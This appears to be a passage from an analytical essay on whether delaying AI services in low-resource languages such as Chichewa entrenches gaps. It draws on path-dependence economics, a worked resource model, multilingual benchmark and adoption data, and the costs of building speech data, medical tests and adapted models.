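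They are fragile, however. Aya's Burmese group began with 35 keen volunteers, then stopped contributing when civil war broke out. Chair asks how a dataset can survive once the project's money runs out. Safeguards need upkeep too, because people invent new insults and new words for drugs and diseases. A more defensible version of the fifth premise is that a language's tools need regular maintenance and some real users. Instead of the whole country, those users could be clinic staff in a supervised trial, like the Malawian health volunteers who tried five versions of a Chichewa chatbot.

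### When other languages improve first

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) takes its title from the race in which Achilles gives a tortoise a head start. Each time Achilles reaches the place where the tortoise was, it has moved on a little, so it seems that he can never catch it. The well-resourced languages are the tortoise, which illustrates the third premise, that the leaders keep gaining. But a real Achilles does overtake a real tortoise, because he is faster. Whether other languages can catch up depends on how quickly each language is improving, which has to be measured.

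Progress in one language can also help another. Because of cross-lingual transfer, some of what a model learns in English makes it better in Chichewa. After a clinic waits three years, general-purpose models may be much better in Chichewa, even if nobody has launched a Chichewa tool in the meantime. The clinic would then have a safer assistant than it could have had at the start, even if English had gained more over those years.

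Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the use. A mother with a feverish infant needs a correct answer, and she is no worse off if someone in London gets a slightly more elegant one. But a Malawian translator or programmer who competes with Londoners for work may be worse off each time the Londoners' tools improve and the Chichewa ones do not. The third premise therefore matters more for jobs and education than for basic health advice, although much of the debate about waiting is about health.

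### How a lead becomes locked in

Economists have a well-developed theory of leads that are hard to undo. Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everybody joins it. The winning side may not be the better one, and a small reward would not persuade anyone to switch. The example illustrates increasing returns, in which an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it, and path dependence, in which the outcome depends on earlier events as well as present conditions.

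Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example from Arthur. People choose one after another between two techniques. Technique A is worth 10 to the first person and gains 1 for every ten people who have already chosen it. Technique B is worth only 4 to the first person but gains 3 for every ten. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so nobody chooses B. After 90 choices A is worth 19, although B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it.

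Suppose A is an assistant in English, B is the same assistant in Chichewa, and all the users are nurses who read both languages. Launching a poor Chichewa version early achieves nothing, because every nurse still prefers English. The Chichewa version would have to start above 10 to attract the first nurse, and above 13 once 30 nurses have chosen English, so waiting raises the threshold.

People who read only Chichewa change the result because they cannot use A, the English system. They take B, the Chichewa one, when it is worth 4, and once 40 of them have done so it is worth 16. Bilingual nurses would then prefer it too, unless 60 or more people had already chosen English. A system in a new language may therefore depend on people with no alternative to be its first users. They would be using it at its worst, unable to check its answers against English ones. Arthur's payoffs are all positive,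 so they don't account for the harm from a wrong dose.

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). An inventor arranged the letters on an early typewriter partly to stop its moving parts from jamming. The United States had only about 5,000 of these machines at the start of the 1880s. Schools then began to teach touch typing on this layout, which gave firms a reason to buy QWERTY machines and more typists a reason to learn them. By the mid-1890s QWERTY had become the standard, just as better engineering was removing the original reason for it. David argues that this happened because the parts of the system had to fit together, costs fell as more people used it, and the investment was hard to reverse.

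David's first two conditions are present in AI. A tokenizer, a model and its guard model have to work together, and a Chichewa medical exam costs the same to write for a hundred users as for a million. The software doesn't meet his third condition, that the investment be hard to reverse, because companies keep replacing their models and can change the training data or the tokenizer each time.

People's habits are harder to change. David noticed that retraining typists cost more than converting typewriters. Khanna and Li fear that AI could speed up language shift, in which people abandon their language for a more dominant one, though this is still a prediction. Children who learn to study in English because the AI tutor works best in English may not go back when a good Chichewa tutor appears. That would probably be the most lasting form of entrenchment, because later improvements in the software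 would not reverse it.

The QWERTY example can also be used against launching early. David complains that competition drove the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". If health ministries across southern Africa quickly built their services around an assistant with the faults that Helm and colleagues describe, they might find it as hard to replace as QWERTY.

Nobody has settled how common lock-in is. David called it an open empirical question, though he suspected there were many more cases. His main critics, Liebowitz and Margolis, point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that early choices often persist harmlessly, like the habit of parting one's hair on the left, and that others turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. They count lock-in as a market failure only when people are stuck with a worse outcome even though a better one was known and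 feasible. They doubt that this happens often, because people who can see a loss coming have a reason to prevent it. For instance, a supplier with a better product can sell it below cost until enough people use it, then raise the price.

The critics made a good case on QWERTY itself. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Puffert recounts that Liebowitz and Margolis showed those experiments were dubious and cited studies that put the rival's advantage at 2–6%. In the abstract of *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David replies that their classification is of limited use to historians and misleading for policy.

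Their pricing remedy would do little for Chichewa. A company that lost money on the language for five years could not count on raising its prices afterwards, because many of its users would still be poor. Those users could benefit greatly while adding little to anyone's profits. Governments and foundations can pay for such a benefit, so the gap may be fixable even when no company has a reason to fix it.

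British coal wagons are a closer parallel than keyboards. Puffert cites an estimate that replacing the small, outdated wagons with larger ones under the railways' control would have saved about 56% of operating costs. But many of the wagons belonged to the collieries, regulation protected the owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The small wagons survived until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War, after which the problem was soon fixed. Puffert is not neutral, as he was David's research assistant on the QWERTY article, but this case does not depend on disputed typing tests.

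Similarly, the clinic, the ministry and several AI companies would all gain from a Chichewa medical exam, but each might gain too little to pay for it alone. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) warns that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change a locked-in outcome. Having a single body pay for the exam and let everyone use it would probably achieve more than giving each company a small grant.

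### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows when waiting only causes delay and when it entrenches the gap. Suppose a language's "resource stock", meaning its usable data, tests, tools and trained people, is 60 points today. It loses 10% a year as tests go out of date, specialists leave and projects close. Public funding adds 4 points a year. Once the service is open, companies add another 6 points a year, but only while the stock is at least 50. Below that level, the product is too poor to be worth their effort.

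Each year the stock loses 10% and gains whatever funders and companies add. It moves towards the level at which the loss equals the additions. That level is 100 if they add 10 a year and 40 if they add 4.

| Policy | Stock after 6 years | After 7 years | After 20 years | Heading towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 78.7 | 80.9 | 95.1 | 100 |
| Open after 6 years | 50.6 | 55.6 | 88.7 | 100 |
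| Open after 7 years | 50.6 | 49.6 | 42.4 | 40 |
| Open after 7 years, with public funding of 6 until then and 4 afterwards | 60.0 | 60.0 | 89.8 | 100 |

The six-year wait sets the language back only temporarily. When the wait ends, the language is 28 points behind where an immediate opening would have put it, but by year 20 the gap is about 6 points and still shrinking. A seven-year wait entrenches the gap. The stock falls to just under 50, the companies stay away even after the service opens, and the language declines towards 40.

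Public funding of 6 a year exactly replaces what the stock loses, so the stock stays at 60 however long the wait lasts, and companies have a reason to join whenever the service opens. Even 5 a year would keep the stock above 50 indefinitely. Whether the language recovers therefore depends on how much people fund during the wait, and the length of the wait matters only if they fund too little.

The declining language can also still recover. A single extra contribution of half a point at the end of year seven would lift it back over 50 and bring the companies in. By year 20, recovery would take about 7.6 points, and it would never take more than 10. Liebowitz and Margolis would point out that the gap is permanent only if nobody pays to close it.

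The example leaves out the harm that an early service might do to its users, and the entrenchment depends on an assumed threshold of 50. If companies contributed whatever the stock, waiting would cause only a delay. If they required a stock of 70, opening today would not attract them either.

A language that starts at 45 is already in that position. Launching its service now brings in no companies, and with public funding of 4 a year the language declines towards 40 with or without a launch. With public funding of 6 a year, it would pass 50 after four years, and a launch would then be worthwhile for the companies.

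## Is the gap widening, stable or closing?

The worked example assumed how quickly a language gains and loses resources. These rates are harder to check in real languages, partly because "the gap" can mean three things. The supply gap is the difference in how many models and datasets developers have made for each language. The quality gap is the difference in how well models perform in each language. The use gap is the difference in how many people use AI.

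The gaps in model quality, number of models and access can move in different directions. If Anthropic released a model that was much better at Chichewa, the quality gap would shrink, but the number of Chichewa models would hardly change, and a Malawian household without internet access still couldn't use any of them.

The supply gap is growing in absolute terms, while the quality gap has shrunk sharply in the few languages whose scores can be compared over time. The use gap between rich and poor countries is growing in percentage points but has barely changed in proportion, and the data do not show that language is causing the growth.

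### How many models each language has

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest count of the AI models and datasets available in each language. It covers 6,003 languages and counts what is on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models and datasets. The count includes speech systems and small single-purpose models as well as chatbots. To track changes over time, the study uses archived copies of the site from each December between 2020 and 2025.

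The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when every language has the same number of models and close to 1 when one language has them all. The result was 0.910, the same as if 9% of languages shared everything equally and the other 91% had nothing. Without multilingual models and datasets, the coefficient rose to 0.966, equivalent to about 3% of languages sharing everything equally.

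The figures 0.910 and 0.966 describe the same collection, so the difference between them is not a trend. Multilingual models make supply look more even because a single model may list hundreds of languages, including some it handles badly.

The number of models per language roughly follows a power law, in which the language at rank *k* has a number of models proportional to 1/*k*^α. A larger α means a steeper drop. Among the top-ranked languages α is 0.89, so the 20th language has a little over half as many models as the 10th. Past about rank 116, where Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, sits, α is 1.69, so the 400th language has less than a third as many as the 200th. Nearly all the languages above that rank are official languages of states or international bodies, with schools, publishers and civil servants who produce text in them.

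English has gained up to 50,000 new models in a year. Languages at the bottom, such as Kuanyama and Kwangali in southern Africa, gain 4.15 a year on average. The absolute gap in the number of models is therefore widening.

Occhini and colleagues also say that the divide is widening "exponentially", which is harder to establish. A language that goes from 4 models to 8 in a year has doubled its supply while falling tens of thousands of models further behind English. The study's yearly figures on how far the counts depart from Zipf's law, a power law with an exponent of 1, don't establish exponential widening either, because they measure how well the counts fit a curve, and very unequal counts can fit it well. For models, the departure grew from 0.417 in 2020 to 1.130 in 2023, then fell to 0.668 in 2024. The study is much stronger evidence that supply is extremely concentrated than that the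 concentration is accelerating.

The number of models is also a poor measure of what people can do with them. Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that a model's presence on Hugging Face shows only that somebody tried to make one, and that it may not work. They describe English as "overresourced", because one more English model adds almost nothing to what its speakers already have. The first good model in Kuanyama would matter far more than another 10,000 in English. Some of the most capable models, including Claude and Gemini, are not on the site, so a large improvement in their Chichewa would not change the count.

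The study is more useful for showing which languages get attention. Among languages with at least one model, a language with ten times as many speakers as another tends to have only about twice as many models. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Several Saami languages of Finland also have far more models than expected for their very small numbers of speakers, which the researchers attribute to the European Union's support for minority languages.

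National wealth alone does not produce this result. At least one model exists for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, compared with 14% of those in the United States and 6.8% of those in Australia. So a small language need not come last, but it seems to need an institution that cares about it. Occhini and colleagues identify 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models or other language technologies even though the foundations for building more are in place. They add that this readiness does not show whether the speakers want more of these technologies.

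The study's evidence for lock-in is weaker. Occhini and colleagues estimated how many people speak a language that at least one ready-to-use chatbot covers. Between 2020 and 2024 this number grew much faster than the number of people using mobile phones, personal computers or electric cars did when those were new, and then growth slowed. They interpret the slowdown as a sign that developers are refining AI in the leading languages instead of reaching new ones.

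It could equally mean that most of the people chatbots could easily reach had already been counted. A language counts as covered once one chatbot is available in it, so later improvements to that chatbot don't add its speakers to the total again. The comparison with phones is also uneven, because the phone figures count people who have a phone, while the chatbot figures count people who could use a chatbot.

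### How well models perform

The clearest before-and-after figures come from Anthropic, which reports its models' scores in other languages relative to English on translated versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table below compares its 2025 figures with its current ones for its large Opus models and its small, cheap Haiku models.

| Language | Opus 4 | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
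|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0% | 99.3% | 94.6% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 99.2% | 80.1% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 98.6% | 72.9% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 98.3% | 64.7% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 96.3% | 46.1% | 87.0% |

In both families, the gap with English narrowed in all 14 other languages, and it narrowed most in those that had been furthest behind. Opus 4's score in Yoruba was 21% below its score in English, while Opus 5.5's is less than 4% below. The change in the small models is more striking. If Haiku 3.5 got 75% of the questions right in English, it got about 35% right in Yoruba, only about 10 points more than it would have got by guessing among four options.

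Two things make the improvement look somewhat larger or neater than it is. The older scores come from a different set of translations, and the newer ones leave out questions that went unanswered or that a safety filter blocked, up to 1.7% of the questions for any score. That share is small, but so is the remaining gap for the best model in the current table, Claude Fable 5.2, whose Yoruba score is only 1.5% below its English score.

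The gap in scores can also shrink because the test is too easy. A model that already answers nearly every English question correctly cannot raise its English score much, so its scores in other languages catch up even if its English is still improving. A harder test might show a larger gap, but none of this could plausibly account for a rise from 46% to 87%.

A small gap in scores can mean many more mistakes. Suppose Haiku 5.5 gets 90% of the questions right in English. At 87% of its English score, it gets about 78% right in Yoruba, so it makes about 22 mistakes per 100 questions, compared with 10 in English. If Fable 5.2 gets 95% right in English, it makes about 6 mistakes per 100 in Yoruba, compared with 5.

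The choice of model matters much more in Yoruba than in Spanish. Going from Anthropic's best model to its cheapest lowers the relative score by 1.7 points in Spanish and by 11.5 in Yoruba. A clinic with little money is more likely to use a cheap model and to be in a place where people speak a language like Yoruba, so it may still face a gap that the best models have almost closed.

For other languages, the published figures are averages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an average of 94.0% correct on Global MMLU, a version of the test in 42 languages, including Igbo and Chichewa. On MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten languages of India, the average was 93.0%. Both results are impressive, and the MILU result is especially useful because the test does not rely only on translated questions about subjects such as American law.

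But an average over 42 languages can hide a bad result in one of them. If 41 languages averaged 95%, the last could be as low as 53% and the average would still be 94%. Anthropic must have a Chichewa score to calculate its average, and publishing it would take almost no effort. That score would be the most useful single number for the Malawian clinic, although the clinic would still need a test on medical questions.

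Multiple-choice tests also measure mainly whether a model understands a question and knows the answer, and writing is harder. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares models on several tasks and finds that translating from English or French into African languages is notably more difficult than the others. Every model did better in English than on average in the African languages. Zulu and Hausa ranked in the middle, and Wolof, a major language of Senegal, ranked last. The models include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, which are well behind today's best, so the report's measure of the gap is out of date.

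The difference between tasks probably isn't closing. In early-2026 experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, strong models still drifted into other languages when writing at length in the languages with the least data. On one of the medical tasks in *HealMed*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13 points lower in Zulu than in English. Near-equal scores on a general-knowledge test are therefore good news for a nurse who wants to ask a question in Chichewa, but weaker evidence that she will get a clear and correct explanation in that language.

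### Languages without a score

For most languages, nobody can tell whether the quality gap is closing, because no suitable test exists. Occhini and colleagues searched computational linguistics papers for benchmarks and found that a language past about rank 196 in their list is more likely than not to have no benchmark. Their search was strict and missed tests published elsewhere, so actual coverage is somewhat better.

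*Nsanku* (2026) tests translation in 43 Ghanaian languages. Only one of them, Twi, had appeared in a major multilingual translation benchmark before, so there was no way to tell from those benchmarks whether a model that handled Twi could manage the other 42.

The 42 languages in Global MMLU also include no Indigenous languages of the Americas or Australia. Steven Bird's work suggests that some speakers of these languages would not mind the omission, but for those who want AI in their language, a rising average on this test is not evidence of progress.

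The languages with good records are likely to be the ones that improved most. A company that tests its model in Yoruba can find weaknesses and work on them, but it may not notice weaknesses in a language it doesn't test. Yoruba also has tens of millions of speakers and more text online than most African languages. The 6,900 or so languages without good records may not have improved as much.

### How many people use AI

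Misra and colleagues provide the best available estimates of whether language itself limits AI use. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 8.5% to 9.9% in countries whose dominant language had little data and from 17.2% to 21.3% elsewhere, widening the gap from 8.7 to 11.4 percentage points. After adjustment for income, connection and age, the gap also appeared to grow, from 1.2 to 2.1 points, but both adjusted estimates are very uncertain.

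To test for a change in the gap, the researchers compared how much use had risen in the two groups, adjusting for the same differences between countries. They found a change of 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00, and rightly report no detectable change. But one year of data was too little to show that the gap was stable, because the interval includes changes almost as large as the entire adjusted gap of 2.1 points.

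The estimates are imprecise because few countries are suitable for comparison. Countries with well-documented languages tend to be richer and better connected, so the methods give most weight to the few that resemble Malawi or Laos in other ways. After this weighting, the comparison group carried about as much information as 21 countries. The four methods put the language effect between 1.7 and 2.3 points.

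The crude country labels add to the problem. Misra and colleagues had GPT-5 identify each country's dominant language from its entry in the CIA World Factbook. The resulting "high-resource" label is defensible for Angola, where many people now speak Portuguese at home, but not for the Democratic Republic of Congo, where far more people use Lingala, Swahili and other African languages in daily life than French. Benin is labeled high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire low-resource, although French is the official language of both.

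Putting Congo in the wrong group probably hides part of the language effect, because people held back by language then lower the average of the group assumed to have no language barrier. The researchers found similar or larger effects when they changed the classification rules. But national figures don't record which language people use with a chatbot. A student in Malawi who writes to ChatGPT in English adds to use in a "low-resource" country without benefiting from ChatGPT's ability in Chichewa.

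Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives newer data and divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South.

| Share of working-age people using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
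| South as a share of North | 57% | 57% | 56% |

Microsoft emphasises that the gap is widening, and in percentage points it is, but proportionally it has hardly changed. This is common when a technology is spreading. If use doubled in both groups, from 20% and 10% to 40% and 20%, the gap would grow from 10 points to 20, although neither group had grown faster. The gap in points can close only later, when the leading group is running out of new users. These figures therefore can't show whether the South will catch up.

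These figures don't measure language either. About 90% of people in the North have internet access, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing the number of AI users by the number of people online gives roughly 31% and 23%, a much smaller difference, and some of what remains comes from schooling and income. The figures also don't independently confirm Misra and colleagues' results, because both rely on Microsoft's usage data, adjusted for the devices people use in each country.

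### When better models bring more users

Some countries are catching up quickly. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan, compared with 18% worldwide. Microsoft cites better performance in local languages as one of the main reasons. In South Korea, ChatGPT use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English on a general-knowledge test. By 2025, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points of each other on a harder test.

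The timing fits, but at the same time OpenAI added popular image tools and Japan's government brought in policies to encourage AI. Both countries are also rich and well connected, and their languages have plenty of data. What happened there doesn't show that better AI in Chichewa would have the same effect in Malawi, where most people lack regular internet access.

Laos is a more relevant case because Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* had named it and Malawi as examples of countries with low-resource languages where adoption was low even after adjusting for income and internet access. Since the first half of 2025, the share of people using AI in Laos has risen by 31%. In Cambodia, which Misra and colleagues also class as low-resource, it has risen by 25%. Malawi is not on Microsoft's list of the 15 economies where AI use is growing fastest.

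A large percentage rise can come from a small base. If 8% of people in a country used AI, a 31% rise would take the figure to only 10.5%. Still, AI use has been growing faster in Laos and Cambodia than in the Global North as a whole, where it rose 20%. A low-resource language evidently does not prevent a country from catching up, though it is unclear from these figures how many of the new users write in Lao or Khmer.

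### What this means for the case against waiting

The third premise of the case against waiting was that languages with a service keep gaining while others wait. The supply figures support this, since English gains thousands of models for each one in Kuanyama. The quality figures, where they exist, are evidence against it. Models improved more in Yoruba than in English on the same kind of test, so a clinic that waited from 2025 to 2026 would have faced a smaller gap on that measure.

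This also weakens the fourth premise, that a lead is hard to undo. The disadvantage in Haiku's Yoruba score fell from 54% to 13% within a few generations of models, whereas the QWERTY keyboard has dominated for a century. But this happened in software, where lock-in was always less likely. None of the data track people's study habits or cover safeguards, which may improve more slowly than general knowledge.

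The second premise was that use makes a system better. In South Korea, the model improved first, and then the number of users rose. The extra users may have led to further improvements, but Microsoft's figures do not measure this. If use mostly results from better quality, launching a poor Chichewa assistant in the hope that use will improve it is unlikely to work.

The share of people who use AI is not evidence for the first premise, that access is a benefit. Someone who is told the wrong dose by a chatbot counts as a user just like someone who is told the right one.

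### What a real test would need

None of these studies compares languages in which a developer delayed a service with similar languages in which it did not, so we cannot tell how much of any gap is due to waiting. Kuanyama, for example, has few models, but nobody knows whether it would have more if a company had launched a chatbot in it five years ago.

Comparing languages that got a service early with those that got it late would be misleading, because companies usually start with languages that have more data, richer speakers and better prospects, and these would probably have pulled ahead anyway. A fair test would need groups of languages that were similar in these ways at the start, and a reason for the delay unrelated to their prospects. For example, a developer with enough staff to prepare only 10 of 20 equally ready languages in the first year could choose the 10 at random.

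The delay would also have to leave people without a similar service for a substantial time. Google's delay in opening Bard to more languages would make a weak natural experiment because it lasted only months and people could use ChatGPT in the meantime. A specialised service, such as an assistant that works with clinic records, would be a better subject than a general chatbot because users could not easily get the same thing elsewhere.

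Researchers would then have to keep measuring long after the wait was over. Suppose the assistant launched in ten languages in 2027 and in ten similar ones in 2031, and that its answers in 2031 were 85% accurate in the first group and 75% in the second. That difference would show only that the delay had set the second group back. If the groups were level by 2036, the delay would not have entrenched the gap in accuracy. If an 8-point gap remained and had stopped shrinking, it probably would have. The researchers would need to track use and harm in the same way, because people's habits could stay the same even after accuracy caught up.

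They should also vary the funding, which decided the outcome in the worked example. Half the languages in each group could receive money for data and tests from the start, to show whether waiting with funding turns out differently from waiting without it.

Such a trial would be slow and expensive. It would need many languages, because it would measure what happens to each language, and a million Chichewa users would still count as one case. The languages also could not be too closely related, since cross-lingual transfer might carry improvements from one group to the other and hide the effect of the delay.

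A trial within Malawi would be much easier. The health ministry could give the assistant to some districts a year before others and compare mistakes, referrals and deaths. This would be well worth doing, because it would test whether early access helps patients. It could not test for entrenchment, because every district would use the same language and the same model, and any improvements the early districts made to the assistant would reach the late ones too.

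## What it costs to bring a language in, and who pays

In the worked example, waiting did lasting damage only when funding ran short in the meantime. For a language like Chichewa, the sums needed are small for a government or an AI company. At the rates recent projects have paid, 500 hours of recorded speech would cost about $120,000, and a medical test of 1,000 questions could cost less than $10,000. It is harder to find enough people who write the language well, or anyone with a reason to pay for data that competitors can use for free.

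### What an hour of speech costs

African Next Voices recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, according to Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages*. The full cost was probably higher, because Meta also gave money (Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, 2025).

Researchers at the Indian Institute of Science received $2 million from the Gates Foundation and German development aid for two projects, RESPIN and SYSPIN, which planned to record about 12,000 hours of speech in nine languages. Project Vaani, which Google funds at the same institute, aims to record 150,000 hours across 773 districts of India. Sakshi Education's *Project Vaani* gives an estimated cost of $30–40 million, but this is the least reliable of these figures because it comes from an education website, not a published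 budget.

The team behind NaijaVoices, a collection of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba speech, puts the collection's true cost at more than $600,000, according to *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues, 2025).

| Project | Money | Hours | Money per hour | Kind of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices | $2.2 million | 9,000 | $244 | Read and spontaneous |
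| RESPIN and SYSPIN | $2 million | 12,000 planned | $167 | Read |
| Project Vaani | $30–40 million | 150,000 planned | $200–267 | Spontaneous |
| NaijaVoices | Over $600,000 | 1,800 | $333 | Read |

Some hours of recorded speech are more useful than others. In RESPIN, people read out prepared sentences about farming and finance, as Kernel's *Our Languages, Our Data* (2023) describes, so a transcript exists before anyone speaks. In Vaani, people describe pictures in whatever language they use at home. This captures how they really talk, but someone then has to transcribe the recordings. Analytics India Magazine reports that the team is transcribing only about 10% by hand.

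### A budget for 500 hours of Chichewa

*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) lists the pay for everyone who worked on its 3,005 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages. The project appears to be the Kenyan part of African Next Voices. Suppose a team in Malawi paid the same rates for 500 hours of spontaneous Chichewa, recording one hour per speaker.

| Item | Kenyan rate in shillings | Dollars per hour of speech | 500 hours |
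|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 2,000 per accepted hour | $15.40 | $7,700 |
| Recruiter | 700 per speaker | $5.40 | $2,700 |
| Transcriber | 5,000 per hour | $38.50 | $19,200 |
| Reviewer | 3,500 per hour | $26.90 | $13,500 |
| Total | 11,200 | $86.20 | $43,100 |

The table uses an exchange rate of 130 shillings to the dollar and is based on the assumption that transcribers and reviewers earned these rates per hour of audio, not per hour of work. Wanzare and colleagues do not specify which applies to transcribers, but 5,000 shillings per hour of work would be a very high wage in Kenya.

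At African Next Voices' overall rate, the same 500 hours would cost $122,000. The additional $79,000 would have to cover costs the table omits, such as staff, the recording app, servers, transport, venues and meals. DeRenzi and colleagues estimate that human speech data costs more than $100–150 an hour even in the best case, so $86 an hour is too low for a whole project.

The Kenyan speakers were also not typical patients. About 64% had been to college or university, and people over 50 were hard to recruit. Healthcare accounted for roughly 8% of the hours, or about 50 hours per language, because the project had reserved 40% for farming and food. A Malawian clinic that needed a system to understand elderly villagers describing their symptoms would have to pay for more recruiting and more recordings of medical speech.

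### The shortage of people who can write it down

Transcription is the least certain cost in the budget. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, measured how long it took in Bambara, a major language of Mali. Ten transcribers corrected machine-made transcripts of 53 hours of speech over 25 working days. Each hour of speech took about 36 hours of work at home, where power cuts and bad connections slowed them down. It took about 30 hours when three of them worked for a day in a supervised office. An hour of English speech typically takes 3 to 6 hours.

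All nine transcribers who answered a survey had degrees, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years. Malian schools teach in French, so even a fluent, well-educated speaker may have little practice spelling Bambara, and money can't quickly fix that. At 36 hours of work per hour of speech, transcribing 500 hours of speech would take ten people about a year. If they earned $3 an hour, transcription would cost $108 per hour of speech instead of $38.50, and the total in the table would rise from $86 to about $156.

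Chichewa is probably quicker to transcribe, because Malawian schools teach it. The World Bank's 7,000 hours of Chichewa radio are presumably cheap to obtain because the recordings already exist, though Nation Online gives no budget for the project. Transcribing and reviewing all of them at Kenyan rates would cost about $458,000. Developers can avoid most of that expense, because a model can learn the sounds of a language from untranscribed recordings and then learn to write them from a few hundred transcribed hours.

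Another way to save money is to have one AI model write sentences and another read them aloud. DeRenzi, of Dimagi, the company behind the health chatbot in Dowa, and colleagues produced more than 2,500 hours of artificial speech this way, for under 1% of the cost of real speech. That excludes the cost of building the models that read the sentences aloud. A Hausa speech recogniser trained on 250 hours of real speech and 250 hours of artificial speech did as well as one trained on 500 hours of real speech. If real speech costs $100–150 an hour, replacing 250 hours of it would save about $25,000–37,500.

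The benefit in Chichewa was much smaller. Errors fell by about 6.5%, so a system that got 40 words in 100 wrong would still get about 37 wrong. The artificial voices were also all male, because the researchers had trained them on recordings of men reading the Bible. That would be a problem for a system used in a maternity clinic. For now, artificial speech can only supplement recordings of real speakers.

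### Text, translation and tests

Some languages need more basic work before anyone can collect training data. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* points out that such data depends on simpler digital foundations. If a language has no agreed spelling or usable keyboard, its speakers cannot easily produce text to collect. Chichewa has both, as well as newspapers and government archives. The Malawian project is assembling licensed material from such sources, according to ITWeb.

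New text has no standard price. In Kenya, Wanzare and colleagues paid about $0.08 for each sentence written or translated. The Nigerian project behind *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a test of speech translation, paid $0.50 for each translated sentence and spent more than $11,000 in all. An hour of accepted scripted speech needs 800 to 1,000 sentences. At the Kenyan rate, these cost $62–77 if none are reused, which is at least four times what the speaker earns for that hour.

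Building a test costs much less than collecting speech data. Suppose a Malawian team translates 1,000 medical questions of five sentences each at the Nigerian rate, for $2,500. Two clinicians then spend ten minutes each on every question, at $10 an hour, for another $3,300. The total of $5,800 is about what African Next Voices spent on 24 hours of speech. The team would need to write some new questions every year, because models may learn the old ones from the web, but the test would still be one of the best purchases a health ministry could make. Safety tests and guard models would cost extra.

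Some developers try to avoid human translation by having a system translate an English sentence into another language and back, then measuring how much of the original survives. This is useful for comparing translation systems in a language that has no tests. But it can't show that the text in the other language is good, because a system that returned the English sentence unchanged both times would get a perfect score.

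### Adapting a model that already exists

There is far too little Chichewa text to train a model from scratch. Developers usually take a finished multilingual model and train it further on text in the language they want to add, a method called continued pretraining. *BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"), a paper from Microsoft by Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), sets out a procedure for this. The first step is to sort languages by how many words each has in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text.

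| Tier | Words of web text | Suggested route |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-low | Up to 5 million | Translate into English and back |
| Low | 5 million to 2 billion | Continued pretraining, then instruction data |
| Mid | 2 billion to 100 billion | Light adaptation, for example to one subject |
| High | Over 100 billion | Existing models already work well |

These tiers count only text, while the six classes of Joshi and colleagues also count labelled datasets. Zamir and colleagues put Chichewa and Māori in the low tier and Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, in the extreme-low tier.

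For Chichewa, they gathered real web text and had a large model rewrite it to remove noise and errors. They added educational text machine-translated from English, along with some English text so that the model they were training would not forget English. They trained the model on this mixture, then on sample requests and answers in both languages.

The last step combines the new Chichewa expert with the original model. If *G* is the original before it learned to follow instructions, *I* is the version that follows them and *E* is the Chichewa expert, the merged model is

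*M* = *G* + *α*(*I* − *G*) + *β*(*E* − *G*).

For every number in the model, the formula starts from the original value, then adds a share *α* of the change from learning to follow instructions and a share *β* of the change from learning Chichewa. If a number was 2.0 in *G*, 2.4 in *I* and 1.7 in *E*, and both shares are one half, it becomes 2.0 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 2.05. Merging takes no further training and is meant to keep the original model's other languages and safety behaviour.

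The Chichewa and Māori models scored about 12% higher on average than strong multilingual models across 12 benchmarks. Versions with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) outscored a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. This result is valuable for Malawi because a small model is cheaper to run and a clinic could keep it on its own computer.

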